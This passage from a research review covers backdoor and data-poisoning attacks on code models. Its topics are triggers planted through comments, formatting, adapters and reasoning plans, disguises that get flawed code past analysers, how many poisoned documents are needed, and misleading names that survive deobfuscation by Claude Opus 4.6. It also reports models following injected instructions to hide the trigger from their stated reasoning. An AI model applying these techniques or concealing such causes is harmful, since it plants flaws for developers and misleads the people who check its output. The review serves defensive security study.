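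Poisoning had no consistent effect on general performance. It did not worsen perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts real code. On HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, the small model solved 17.68% within 50 tries after three passes over clean data and 14.63% after three passes over poisoned data, a gap of about five problems. After one pass, the poisoned models were slightly ahead, and at the end of training the larger poisoned models beat their clean counterpart by about three percentage points. These differences look more like noise than a sign that a model's owner could use to detect poisoning.

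### Rewriting the target

*An LLM-Assisted Easy-to-Trigger Backdoor Attack on Code Completion Models* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes two weaknesses of putting poison in comments. A developer can strip comments before training, and if the attack works, a static analyser can catch the model's insecure code before anyone uses it. The paper's attack, CodeBreaker, puts the insecure code back into ordinary code but disguises it. GPT-4 rewrites the insecure passage so that it still has the flaw but no longer matches the analysers' rules, and the attacker keeps the versions that pass. The model then learns to write the disguised version, so both the training files and the model's later suggestions can evade the analysers.

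In tests on 15 flaws, every rewritten passage got past the three analysers that had guided the rewriting. CodeQL, one of two analysers held back from that process, still caught 38% of the rewrites for one flaw and 18% for another, so a disguise fitted to one set of tools works only partly against others. Getting past GPT-4 as a reviewer took heavier changes, which make the target code harder for a small model to reproduce. In the cross-site scripting test, 97.2% of the disguised code that the model wrote worked when the disguise was meant for static analysers, compared with 84.6% for the heaviest of the three versions.

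The team reran the older attacks alongside their own for three flaws, again with the small CodeGen model and 160 poisoned files in 80,000. The table below shows the results for cross-site scripting, with a fixed comment as the trigger. The last column counts insecure suggestions out of 400 after one, two and three passes through the data, before any scanning.

| Attack | The target in the planted files | Prompts with a hit in ten tries, four flaws, in Aghakhani and colleagues | Insecure suggestions of 400, one flaw, in Yan, Wang and colleagues |
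|---|---|---|---|
| Plain insertion | In the code | 41.9% | 154, 162, 154 |
| COVERT | In a docstring | 41.3% | 25, 29, 32 |
| TrojanPuzzle | In a docstring, one word missing | 20.4% | 14, 37, 45 |
| CodeBreaker | In the code, disguised | – | 178, 138, 123 |

CodeBreaker produced roughly as many insecure suggestions as plain insertion, so its disguise barely reduced the attack's success. COVERT did far worse than in its original tests. Part of the reason is the trigger, since COVERT's counts rose to between 72 and 118 when an arbitrary import line replaced the comment. These counts are also for the flaw on which every attack did worst in the original tests, and they come from a team testing competitors to its own method. COVERT's 41% should therefore not be taken as a general figure.

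The risk was also uneven across prompts. After one pass, all 154 insecure suggestions from plain insertion came from 22 of the 40 prompts, about seven in ten suggestions for each of those prompts. The other 18 produced none. A programmer working in an affected file would see insecure code repeatedly, but a tester who tried a few other files might never see it.

CodeBreaker kept perplexity and HumanEval scores close to those of a clean model. When the trigger was a comment, the backdoor rarely activated without it. The model made two insecure suggestions in 400 without the comment after the first training pass, and none after later passes. When the trigger was the arbitrary import line, the model made 73 insecure suggestions in 400 without it after the first pass and 15 after the third. Yan, Wang and colleagues suggest that a line of code looks too much like normal programming for the model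 to treat it as a distinct signal.

### Formatting as the trigger

These experiments all used models that are small or old by 2026 standards, but *Poison with Style* (Tran, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026) used Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model with 32 billion weights. The trigger is the layout of the developer's existing code. Many teams run a formatter, a program that arranges spacing and line breaks in a fixed style, and 68% of the leading Python projects on GitHub that the researchers examined required one. A developer whose formatter produces the trigger style supplies the trigger with every request, without the attacker's involvement and without any unusual word for a reviewer to find.

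The attacker in this experiment fine-tunes an open model and publishes it as a secure coding model. This is model poisoning, which goes beyond planting data and removes most of the limits in the earlier experiments. The fine-tuning has two rounds. In the first, the model learns to recognise formatting styles and continue code in the same style. In the second, it trains on between 13,638 and 32,706 samples, depending on the flaw. Half contain the trigger and an insecure answer, and half contain neither, so the poisoning rate in this round is 50%, compared with 0.2% in the CodeGen experiments. Many samples come in pairs, one with the trigger and one without, which teach the model to distinguish the two.

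The table gives the percentage of completions that contain the flaw when the code has the trigger style, followed by the percentage for unformatted code in brackets. The generated scripts came from the same process as the training data. The relevant real scripts are public code that performs a task where the flaw could arise, and the random real scripts are 1,000 public scripts of any kind.

| Flaw | Generated scripts | Relevant real scripts | Random real scripts |
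|---|---|---|---|
| Poor input validation (CWE-20) | 94.9 (3.2) | 90.9 (5.8) | 46.8 (1.4) |
| Path traversal (CWE-22) | 87.6 (12.8) | 64.8 (5.4) | 29.8 (0.0) |
| Command injection (CWE-78) | 93.0 (24.4) | 80.9 (3.6) | 30.8 (0.4) |
| Cross-site scripting (CWE-79) | 94.1 (17.7) | 95.2 (9.5) | 83.2 (0.6) |
| SQL injection (CWE-89) | 67.2 (25.3) | 35.3 (1.1) | 1.0 (0.0) |

The headline ASR of 95% for CWE-20 was measured on scripts that the Qwen model itself had generated for the experiment. The rate was almost as high on relevant real code but roughly halved on random scripts, many of which have no natural place for a given flaw. The poisoned model still put the flaw into nearly half of the random scripts, compared with 0.3% for the original model. SQL injection was much harder to plant in real code, which the team attributes to the model's safety training.

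Tran and colleagues used CodeQL both to select the insecure training samples and to decide which completions counted as insecure. Every success in the table is therefore code that CodeQL catches. A team that scans new code with CodeQL would see these flaws but not learn that a formatter had triggered them, so the paper's claim to stealth applies more to the trigger than to the output.

The attack also reduces ordinary coding ability more than the abstract suggests. The abstract reports a drop of less than 5% on two benchmarks, but in the paper's results, the model poisoned for CWE-20 fell from 85.4% to 80.0% on HumanEval and from 90.5% to 83.6% on MBPP, another set of short Python problems. The model poisoned for SQL injection fell to 73.8% on HumanEval. The original model and its scores are public, so a careful user could notice the loss, though clumsy fine-tuning by an honest developer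 could also cause it.

The method also worked on other models. Averaged over the flaws, the gap between prompts with and without the trigger was 60 points for a Llama model with 70 billion weights and 62.4 points for a DeepSeek model with 14 billion. Size alone does not protect a model from an attacker who controls the fine-tuning. The experiment does not show whether someone who only posts files could plant the same behaviour in a model of this size.

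### A specific trigger or anything unusual

CodeBreaker's import line raised the possibility that a model learns a vaguer trigger than its attacker intended. A preprint from July 2026 examined this in models fine-tuned with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves a model's original weights unchanged and trains a small set of extra ones. People share these extra weights as a separate file called an adapter. The experiments produced 61 poisoned variants of a 350-million-weight CodeGen model, using 17,715 Python functions and poisoning rates from 1% to 20%. Of the eight triggers, three were comments and five were changes to the code itself, such as a renamed variable or dead code.

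Comment triggers had an ASR of 91%, and they produced their own target 268 times as often as a target that belonged to a different trigger. Code triggers, which change the code itself, had an ASR of 31% and a ratio of only 1.25. That ratio is hard to interpret because the five code triggers shared three targets, but a cleaner test also suggested that models barely distinguished one code trigger from another. Models trained on a single code trigger produced its target in 42% to 55% of attempts with code triggers they had never seen. They seem to have learned to produce the target for any odd-looking code.

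Testers are more likely to find such a backdoor by accident, because unusual code other than the exact trigger could also set it off. Comment triggers are narrower, although models that had learned one also responded to ordinary-language paraphrases of it in 14% to 22% of attempts.

The low attack success rate for code triggers contrasts with the earlier results on CodeBERT, where dead-code triggers worked almost every time. This may be because a flaw detector only has to switch between two labels, while a generator has to produce the target output token by token.

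*Poison with Style* also used LoRA and a trigger based on the form of the code, yet its backdoor rarely activated without the trigger. Its model was about 90 times as large, and it was trained on contrasting pairs that showed exactly which difference to respond to. The comparison was also easy, since the prompts without the trigger were unformatted code rather than code in a rival style. Altering parts of the trigger style lowered the ASR only gradually, which suggests that similar styles can also activate the backdoor. How specific a backdoor becomes probably depends on how much the attacker can teach the model about what is *not* a trigger, and someone who posts a few files can teach it less than someone who runs the training.

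### Models that reason before they answer

Some systems write a plan before they write code, so an attacker can target the plan as well. *SABER* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested an attack on a setup where a small model writes the reasoning steps and a larger model turns them into code. The attacker trains the small model on poisoned data and uploads it for others to use. When a request contains the trigger, a slight change to the way one important word is typed, the small model reverses a step in the plan. In one example, a plan to find the largest number in a list compares the numbers the wrong way round, and the larger model follows it and writes a function that returns the smallest.

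Nobody has tampered with the code model, so inspecting it would reveal nothing wrong. But the target here is a logic error, which a simple test of the function would expose. Insecure code, by contrast, usually passes such tests because it does what the programmer asked.

With 6% of the data poisoned, SABER reached an attack success rate (ASR) of 80.95% on one test set and 72.73% on another. The published rates are all multiples of 1/21 for the first set and 1/22 for the second, so each result is probably based on about twenty cases. If so, SABER's lead of 4.76 points over the next-best attack on the first set is a difference of one case. The experiment shows that a poisoned plan can mislead a code model that was not itself poisoned, but it provides little evidence about which trigger works best.

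"Backdoor" can also refer to attacks that involve no training. In *AKRASIA*, Chua, Nambiar and colleagues (2026) attacked six recent reasoning models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, by rewriting the user's prompt. The attacker either runs a service that promises to improve prompts or intercepts them on the network, then adds examples and instructions that tie a trigger to malicious behaviour. The highest average attack success rate was 99.34%.

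This is prompt injection, because the added text contains instructions to the model. An attacker who can rewrite the whole prompt has little need for a hidden trigger, because he can ask for the malicious code directly. The more useful result is that the models often followed a further instruction to leave the trigger out of their explanations. Someone who checks a model's stated reasoning for signs of manipulation may therefore find a plausible explanation that omits the cause. *AKRASIA* does not show that an attacker could plant this behaviour in these models by poisoning their training data.

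### Poisoned coding agents

A programmer may reject the code that a poisoned completion tool suggests, but an agent can run commands itself, so a poisoned agent could act before anyone reads what it wrote. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, November 2026) addresses this risk. The report comes from Microsoft's security researchers and its AI Red Team, which attacks the company's own systems to find weaknesses. It covers post-training, the stage after a model's general pretraining, and describes how poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model) can lead to remote code execution, in which an attacker runs commands on the victim's machine. Such an attack threatens the computer on which the agent is working right away, whereas an insecure program does harm only if someone exploits it later.

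### Who the attacker has to be

A person who posts code controls only the content of some files. A dataset supplier also controls how samples are paired and what share of them is poisoned. A model publisher controls the training too, and can test the backdoor before release. Success rates from different rows of the table are therefore not directly comparable.

| Study or attack | Who the attacker must be | What has to happen next |
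|---|---|---|
| Schuster and colleagues, planted files | Someone who posts code | A developer trains a completion model on the files |
| Schuster and colleagues, direct fine-tuning | Someone who publishes or can alter a model | Programmers use the altered model |
| COVERT and TrojanPuzzle | Someone who posts code | A developer fine-tunes on the files and keeps the comments |
| CodeBreaker | Someone who posts code | A developer fine-tunes on the files after scanning them |
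| Cotroneo and colleagues | Someone who supplies a dataset of descriptions and code | A developer trains on the dataset |
| *Poison with Style* | Someone who publishes a model | Developers with the right formatter adopt the model |
| July 2026 preprint on LoRA | Someone who publishes an adapter | A developer adds the adapter to a model |
| SABER | Someone who publishes a model | Users let it plan for their code model, and a request contains the trigger |
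| *Trained to betray* | Someone who supplies a dataset or publishes a model | A developer trains a coding agent on the data or builds it on the model |
| AKRASIA | None of these: someone who can rewrite the user's prompt | The user sends the rewritten prompt to an untampered model |

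## Measurements of how many poisoned examples are needed

If an attacker needs to control a fixed share of the training data, larger models are harder to poison because they train on more data. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, the attacker must plant 12 million tokens in a corpus of 12 billion, or 260 million in a corpus of 260 billion. If a fixed number of samples is enough, the attacker's work stays the same as the corpus grows, and there are more places to plant them. In earlier pretraining experiments, the assumed amount of poison was a share of the corpus, such as the 0.1% in a 2024 study by Zhang and colleagues.

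### Gibberish from 250 documents

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a collaboration between Anthropic, the UK government's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained language models of four sizes from scratch on about 20 tokens of text per weight, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. The largest model was therefore trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

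The team scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training data. Each document started with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then random tokens. The goal was for the model to produce gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise. They also trained the two smaller models on half and on twice the usual amount of text, to separate the effect of model size from that of corpus size. They ran each combination three times, training 72 models in all.

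The study measured success by perplexity, here a measure of how random the model's own output is. It compared the output with and without the trigger on 300 test passages. An increase in perplexity of 50 already meant visibly degraded text. The table shows the results for 250 poisoned documents, or about 420,000 tokens. The increases are approximate readings from a chart Anthropic published.

| Model size (weights) | Training tokens | Share made up by 250 documents | Rise in perplexity late in training |
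|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 240 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 410 to 520 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 400 to 500 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 400 to 500 |

With 250 poisoned documents, the attack worked on models of every size, although its effect on the smallest was only about half as large. With 500, the effect was equally large on all models, and with 100 the attack failed on every model. The minimum could be lower than 250, because the team tested nothing between 100 and 250. In the successful runs, the two largest models began to produce gibberish after training on roughly 100 to 125 poisoned documents, and the smallest after 150 to 250. Halving or doubling the amount of clean text barely changed these numbers.

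The researchers repeated the test on Pythia, an open research model with 6.9 billion weights, this time training it to switch from English to German. They varied the poisoning rate from 0.1% to 5%, and success again tracked the number of poisoned samples used in training. Putting many poisoned samples in the same training step made each one less effective, perhaps because learning the behaviour takes a certain number of separate updates.

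### Why the number matters more than the share

Fine-tuning gave the same pattern. Souly and colleagues planted the German switch in GPT-3.5-turbo with datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples. In all three, the ASR passed 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples. That is 5% to 9% of the smallest dataset but only 0.05% to 0.09% of the largest. They fitted a formula to the results, where *n* is the size of the dataset and *β* the number of poisoned examples:

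ASR = (2/*n*)^(0.9^*β*)

The formula predicts that a dataset of 100,000 examples needs only about 17% more poisoned examples than one of 1,000 to reach an ASR of 80%. It gives 37 and 32 poisoned examples respectively, fewer than the experiments needed, so it predicts the slow growth better than the counts themselves. The learning rate, which sets how far each example moves the weights, had a much larger effect than dataset size. Across the learning rates tested with 1,000 examples, the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% ranged from 20 to 90.

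Larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset the dilution of poisoned examples by clean data. The trigger's rarity probably helps the attack too, since extra clean text without the trigger doesn't weaken the learned link between the trigger and the poisoned behavior.

Triggerless poisoning lacks that advantage because clean files contain the same situations with safe answers. In the earlier experiments on hidden comments, the 80,000 files would have held about 440 safe examples for cross-site scripting, so 160 poisoned files would make up 27% of the relevant examples. In a corpus of 1.08 million files with the same mix, there would be about 5,900 safe examples, and the same 160 files would make up only 2.6%. To make the insecure line the usual suggestion, an attacker would therefore have to plant more files as the corpus grows. This is a prediction based on how training works;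 Souly and colleagues did not test triggerless attacks.

General damage to a model also depends on the share of its training data that is poisoned. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) trained models on data with a controlled fraction of corrupted tokens and measured how much worse they predicted clean text. The relative rise in perplexity roughly followed *C* × *ε*^*a*, where *ε* is the poisoning rate and *C* and *a* vary with model size and training time. A few hundred poisoned documents in a very large corpus should therefore have almost no effect on a model's perplexity on clean text, even if they create a working backdoor.

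### From gibberish to code

Gibberish is an easy target because almost any random output counts as success, whereas an insecure line of code has to be exact enough to run and fit the program around it. In its account of the study, Anthropic says it is unclear whether the same pattern holds for backdoors in code, which earlier researchers had found harder to plant.

In the closest test of dilution with a code target, Aghakhani and colleagues doubled the number of files, which weakened COVERT only slightly and TrojanPuzzle hardly at all. This is more consistent with attacks needing a fixed number of poisoned examples than a fixed share of the data, but doubling is a weak test compared with the twentyfold range in the pretraining study.

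Insecure code in training data does not necessarily act as poison. Tran and colleagues fine-tuned models on insecure scripts from the Stack, a large public collection of code. For command injection, cross-site scripting and SQL injection, this did not significantly increase the share of insecure output. The researchers attribute this to the small number of such scripts and the variety of things they do. Planted samples have a different effect because they all train the model on the same association.

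Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, ran the 2026 experiment closest to a replication with a code target. Their target was a fixed shell command that downloads and runs the attacker's script. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens of web text. They then trained each model, using only clean data, to act as an agent that runs commands in a terminal.

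With 0.1% of the pretraining tokens poisoned, results depended heavily on the trigger. When the trigger was a file path containing a company's name, which could appear naturally in a user's request, the largest agent produced the command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of prompts, and in 50.9% of single tries. When the trigger was a rare string in text added to the request, the agent did so on 10.5% of prompts and in 1.8% of single tries. Unpoisoned models never produced the command. The file-path trigger worked less often on smaller models, succeeding within 32 tries on 51.9% of prompts for the middle-sized model and 13.1% for the smallest. Individual runs of the middle-sized model ranged from 24.4% to 83.5%.

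The form of the poison made an even larger difference. Documents that stated the planted rule in ordinary prose produced the 92.7% figure, while sample conversations that demonstrated the rule produced 3.2%. A filter that looks for text formatted as a conversation would therefore miss the more effective form.

Hu and colleagues also cut the poison for the rare string from the main experiment's 0.1% of tokens, or about 500,000 documents, to 0.0005%, or 2,500 documents. In a single run at the lower rate, the largest agent produced the command within 32 tries on 1.4% of prompts. Those 2,500 documents contain about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 420,000 that reliably produced gibberish in the 2025 study. The experiments differ in trigger, target and later training, so the comparison can't show which of these caused the weaker result. Still, the result is a good reason not to assume that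 250 documents are enough for any backdoor.

Hu and colleagues used the same corpus size for every model, so their results do not show whether the number of poisoned examples or their share of the corpus matters for this target. A fixed command is also simpler than a flaw that fits each program, and the results do not show whether an attacker could plant such flaws as durably.

### Whether the backdoor survives later training

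Most of the 2025 results come from models at the end of pretraining, before the further training that turns them into products. In a side experiment, Souly and colleagues took models that had learned the German switch and fine-tuned them to answer German questions in English. A hundred such examples cut the ASR of GPT-3.5-turbo to below 30%, and similar training brought Pythia's close to zero. The test favoured the defender because the new examples directly opposed the planted behaviour, and a developer who does not know what an attacker planted cannot choose examples so well.

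*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports a similar result for a backdoor that made a model comply with harmful requests. The attacker planted it during fine-tuning by poisoning 90 of 4,500 refusal examples (2%), which gave an attack success rate of over 90%. Clean preference training, which teaches a model to favour the better of two answers, then deactivated the backdoor. Hu and colleagues used preference data from the same public source, but it lowered the success rate of their file-path trigger only from 92.0% to 91.3%.

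One explanation is that later training mainly removes behavior that its examples contradict. Examples of harmless answers contradict a backdoor that produces harmful ones, but not a backdoor that produces a shell command. If so, training that rewards code for passing tests may not stop a model from writing insecure lines, since code containing them usually passes.

### Getting planted code into a corpus

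An attacker may have to post more poisoned samples than the experiments count, because they count only the samples a model is trained on. If a collector picks up one planted file in ten, an attacker who needs 250 must post 2,500. Anthropic considers getting samples into the training data the real constraint, since an attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could make that page longer. The Pythia result suggests that a longer page would help only up to a point if the extra text fell into a few training steps.

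*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) provides the main evidence that outsiders can get material into web-scale datasets. Besides the purchase of expired domains, it examined Wikipedia edits timed to appear in the periodic copies that dataset builders use, so that the text survives in the copy even if an editor soon removes it from the site. Souly and colleagues cite its estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens, or about 0.27% of Dolma, an open pretraining dataset of three trillion tokens. That is about 8 billion tokens, nearly 20,000 times the amount in the 250 documents. The estimate is an upper limit and concerns prose rather than code. According to Hu and colleagues, a 2026 study by Graf and colleagues found that poisoned content can get through realistic web-crawl pipelines.

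With code, an attacker can publish poisoned files in their own repository, where nobody will revert them, but a collector may never select that repository. Popularity is one common selection criterion. *Beware What You Autocomplete* (2026), for example, describes a research corpus of 1,080,606 Python files from repositories with at least 100 stars. *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars in GitHub* (2024) describes a black market for stars, where start-ups buy them to impress investors, developers to improve their CVs, and criminals to promote malware. *Transferable Backdoor Attacks for Code Models via Sharpness-Aware Adversarial Perturbation* (2026) assumes that an attacker would likewise use stars and copies of a repository to get poisoned code into a training set. The existence of the market is not evidence, however, that anyone has bought stars to poison a model.

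Deduplication may be a stronger barrier than a star threshold. Corpus builders commonly remove exact copies by comparing short fingerprints of files, and near-copies by measuring how much text two files share. Aghakhani and colleagues planted 16 copies each of ten files. If a builder kept one copy of each, the 160 poisoned files would become ten, and their experiments do not show what effect ten would have. Deduplication would remove far fewer of the documents in Hu and colleagues' experiment, because they vary in subject and style.

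Filtering out insecure code is harder because much of it was written without malicious intent. The survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) notes that code models train on terabytes of code from millions of projects, and that insecure patterns are common in public repositories. A planted flaw is therefore one of many, and a filter strict enough to remove it would probably also discard a lot of legitimate code.

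### Counts from different experiments

| Experiment | Stage | Poisoned items | Training data | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues, 13 billion weights | Pretraining | 250 documents | 260 billion tokens | Gibberish | Reliable success |
| Hu and colleagues, 4 billion weights, rare string | Pretraining, then clean training | 2,500 documents | 100 billion tokens | Shell command | 1.4% of prompts in 32 tries |
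| Schuster and colleagues, GPT-2 | Training a completion model | 800 files with the target, 800 others | 2,800 repositories | Weak encryption mode | Top suggestion in 100% of tests |
| Aghakhani and colleagues, COVERT | Fine-tuning | 160 files | 80,000 files | Insecure code | 41% of prompts in ten tries |
| *Data-Efficient Backdoor Attacks on Code Models via Trigger-Neutralized Counterfactual Scoring*, clone detection | Fine-tuning | 56 pairs | 80,000 pairs | Wrong label | 23% with random choice, 78% with scored choice |

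The 160 files in the COVERT experiment are 0.2% of its fine-tuning set. The same percentage of a 260-billion-token corpus would be 520 million tokens, more than 1,200 times what Souly and colleagues planted. The pretraining result shows that large models are vulnerable to at least one kind of backdoor, even though extrapolating from the COVERT percentage would suggest that they are almost impossible to poison.

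The count of 160 does not apply to pretraining either. Fine-tuning data is chosen for one task, the model often trains on it several times, and in most of these experiments no further training follows. In pretraining, a model may train on a planted file only once, among unrelated text, and developers then train the model further. Samples also range in size from a short function to a document of well over a thousand tokens. Even within *Beware What You Autocomplete*, most attacks use 20 poisoned examples, but TrojanPuzzle uses 140 because each of its samples needs seven variants.

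## Tests of wrong names in code a model is asked to deobfuscate

Context poisoning does not change a model's training, so it needs its own experiments. Deobfuscation is a good task for them because much of the work is choosing names.

### How wrong names get into scrambled code

Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it runs as before but is hard to understand. Companies use it to protect code they have to hand over, such as the JavaScript a website sends to visitors' browsers, and malware authors use it to hide what their programs do. Deobfuscation is the attempt to make the code understandable again.

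When an obfuscator replaces a local variable's name with a meaningless one, the original name is lost. Property names, which label the parts of an object, can survive as strings (pieces of text), because JavaScript lets a program look up a property by a string. In an example from *JsDeObsBench* (2025), a benchmark for language models that deobfuscate JavaScript, the obfuscator has turned the name of a built-in function into a string. Obfuscators often collect these strings in one encoded list, the string table, and replace each mention in the code with an instruction that fetches and decodes an entry. The program needs the names while it runs, so anyone who works out the decoding can read them.

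To mislead that reader, the code's owner consistently renames properties before running the obfuscator. The decoding then works perfectly and produces the wrong names.

Running the code will not expose a wrong name, because the name does not change the output. Comparing outputs does reveal mistakes like the one in the *JsDeObsBench* example, where a model's cleaned-up version of a program prints three words in a different order from the original.

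### Earlier tests of misleading names

*Adversarial Examples for Models of Code* (Yefet, Alon and Yahav, 2019) showed how to calculate a new name for one variable that pushes a trained model towards a wrong answer chosen by the attacker. The attack doesn't change the model's weights, and one renaming has a large effect because the variable appears in several places. *Natural Attack for Pre-trained Models of Code* (2022) criticised an existing renaming method for choosing names no developer would accept, and looked for natural ones instead. Both attacks search for names that work against a particular model, so they reveal little about misleading names that haven't been optimised to fool one.

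Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Naming Affect LLMs on Code Analysis Tasks?*, compared replacing names with random strings and replacing them with names shuffled from elsewhere in the code, so that a sorting function could have the name of an encryption routine. Replacing every name in the Java code lowered the code search score from 70.4% to 17.4% with random strings and 17.0% with shuffled names, and the clone detection score from 94.9% to 86.8% and 84.8%, respectively. Shuffled names lowered scores more on average, but the differences were small, and in one comparison the score was slightly higher with shuffled names.

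The design probably kept the gaps small, because Wang and colleagues trained a separate model on each renamed dataset. A model tested on shuffled names had already learned from thousands of examples that names were useless, whereas an analyst's model has learned from ordinary code that names are useful.

Shen and colleagues found a much larger difference in 2026. In one test, they gave a model a function and had it choose between two descriptions, one of the function and one of the unrelated program that had supplied the misleading names. The table gives the percentage of correct choices, where guessing would score 50%.

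| Model | Original names | Placeholders | Misleading names |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 92.8 | 81.4 | 52.4 |
| Llama 3, 70 billion weights | 98.6 | 98.6 | 73.3 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 99.0 | 98.6 | 78.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 99.0 | 99.0 | 76.1 |

Three of the four models did about as well with placeholders as with the original names, so they could work out the function from its structure. The same three lost 20 to 25 points with misleading names. The misleading names therefore caused the drop, rather than the absence of the original ones. Shen and colleagues also tried representative prompting and fine-tuning fixes, but the pattern persisted.

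The 2024 abstract *Evaluation of Large Language Models on Code Obfuscation (Student Abstract)* found that models were better at detecting changed names, even misleading ones, than inserted code such as unused variables. This does not show that models resist misleading names, because a model can notice that a name is odd and still use it.

### The Opus 4.6 case study

Luis Guzmán Lorenzo tested the string table directly in *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation*, a case study from April 2026. After 28 exploratory sessions, he made 192 automated runs under 50 conditions, 183 with Claude Opus 4.6 and nine with Claude Haiku 4.5. In each automated run, the model received the code and a request in a single message and had no tools.

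His main test program, about 130 lines long, simulates forces in a diagram of linked points. The points push one another apart, the links pull like springs, and damping slows the movement until the diagram settles. The second program finds a route across a grid.

One setting in the simulation, properly named "repulsion", controls how strongly the points push apart. Guzmán Lorenzo renamed it "attraction" throughout, left the formula unchanged and ran the obfuscator, which moved the name into the encoded table and replaced its uses with lookups. When Opus 4.6 deobfuscated the program, it decoded the entry and restored the name "attraction", but its comment beside the name correctly described the strength of the repulsion force. A developer who trusted the name and raised the value to draw the points together would push them apart.

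At least one wrong name persisted in every baseline run, eight of eight for the simulation and five of five for the route finder. A run counted as positive if a wrong name appeared anywhere in the model's code, even alongside the right name, so a positive result does not always mean that the wrong name replaced the right one. In one set of five runs, "damping" and its wrong name, "amplification", both appeared every time. "Repulsion" appeared in only one of the five.

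Guzmán Lorenzo also found that in 15 of 17 runs of the simulation, the code kept a wrong name while a comment or the surrounding text described the operation correctly. He scored the runs by hand and knew which names were wrong. The study contains more than 17 positive runs and does not identify which 17 he counted, so the figure is better read as "often" than as a rate.

### Asking for checks and asking for new code

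Telling the model to check the names is a natural defence, but it did not improve them in Guzmán Lorenzo's tests on the simulation. He tried four prompts, three times each. The first asked only for deobfuscation, the second also asked the model to verify the names, the third asked it to check each name against the mathematics, and the fourth warned that the table might be hostile. "Attraction" and "amplification" appeared in the code in all 12 runs. He describes this as verification failing in 12 of 12 runs, but only nine of them included a request to verify. The model took longer on the verification prompts, 52.6 seconds against 36.6.

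Changing the task worked better. The table shows how many of five runs on the simulation contained each name.

| Request | "attraction" (wrong) | "repulsion" (right) | "amplification" (wrong) | "damping" (right) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deobfuscate the code | 5 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Rewrite it with correct names | 4 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Write a fresh implementation | 1 | 5 | 0 | 5 |

When asked for correct names, the model mostly added the right names without removing the wrong ones. When asked for a fresh implementation, it kept "attraction" in only one run in five and "amplification" in none. For the route finder, asking for a fresh implementation got rid of the wrong names in all five runs.

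To check whether the model had got the names right by writing a different program, Guzmán Lorenzo looked for four formulas and four numerical settings in the fresh versions of the simulation, and for three values and four features of the algorithm in those of the route finder. All ten fresh versions contained them, but the check did not compare everything the programs do. Someone investigating suspected malware needs to know what the original file contains, and a rewrite could silently leave out the part that matters. A rewrite is therefore more useful as a source of better names than as a replacement for the recovered code.

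Guzmán Lorenzo also tested a second model as a checker in a small pilot. A fresh copy of Opus or Haiku received the deobfuscated code, with its wrong names and correct comments, and had to verify each name. Each model detected the mismatch in two of three runs, but neither fully corrected the code in any run. A warning from such a checker could still be useful to a person, but an automatic pipeline that used the checker's output would pass on the remaining wrong names.

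### Unrelated words, foreign vocabularies and readable code

The model might have kept "attraction" because it is a plausible word in a physics program. To test this, Guzmán Lorenzo used words of the same length with no connection to the task, such as "combustion" for "repulsion". The model kept these in all five runs when he replaced only two names, and in all five when he replaced every setting name with an unrelated word. It also kept a billing term in the route finder every time, so a wrong name does not have to be plausible to persist.

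The result changed when the replacement names all came from one recognisable field. With a full set of engineering terms, the model corrected the names in all five runs. It may have recognised that the vocabulary belonged to another program and worked out its own names. But the wrong name for repulsion persisted in three of five runs with financial terms and six of eight with game development terms.

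The wrong name "attraction" persisted in all 16 runs across the three levels of obfuscation, but "amplification" disappeared in all six runs at the heaviest level. The obfuscator breaks text into fragments at that level, so a model can copy a name only if it can put the fragments back together.

On readable code, Opus 4.6 corrected the wrong names. In one exploratory session it inferred from the signs in the formulas that several names were the reverse of the truth, and in another it used the objects' fields to tell apart names that Guzmán Lorenzo had swapped. These were single sessions in Claude Code, where the model had tools, so they are not directly comparable with the automated runs. However, wrong names also persisted in a Claude Code session with scrambled code, so the difference in interface is a less likely explanation for the different results. The verifier pilot is harder to reconcile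 with these corrections, because its code was also readable and neither model fully corrected it.

### Why the model keeps the names

The results may only show that the model did what it was asked. If deobfuscation means recovering the source as it was before scrambling, "attraction" is the correct answer, because the source did contain that word. On this view, the mistake is to treat recovered names as descriptions. Guzmán Lorenzo predicts that CASCADE, a Google tool that combines a language model with conventional program analysis, would also restore the planted names, though he did not test it.

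This explains the results of the plain request well, but not the results of the prompts that asked the model to match the names to the mathematics. It also does not explain why the model replaced the engineering terms every time without being asked, even though they were equally part of the source.

Guzmán Lorenzo suggests that a model asked to deobfuscate code does something like translation, using the decoded table as the source text, copying its words, and adding an explanation in the comments. When asked for new code, the model has no source text to translate and uses the right names. This account is consistent with the results for the three kinds of request, but the requests differ in other ways too. A model writing a new implementation has more freedom and can change names safely, whereas renaming things in recovered code risks breaking a connection between two parts of it.

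The remaining possibility is that the model does not check the names. Its correct comments rule out the simplest version of this, in which it does not understand the operation, but it may still describe each line correctly without comparing the description with the name beside it. The longer response times on the verification prompts are weak evidence of checking, since longer answers also take more time.

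The evidence fits best with the model copying whatever names the table yields by default, and not doing so when the task calls for new code or when the names clearly belong somewhere else. Guzmán Lorenzo does not settle on a mechanism. He proposes giving the model two conflicting tables, one with right names and one with wrong names, so that it has to choose between them.

### How far the results reach

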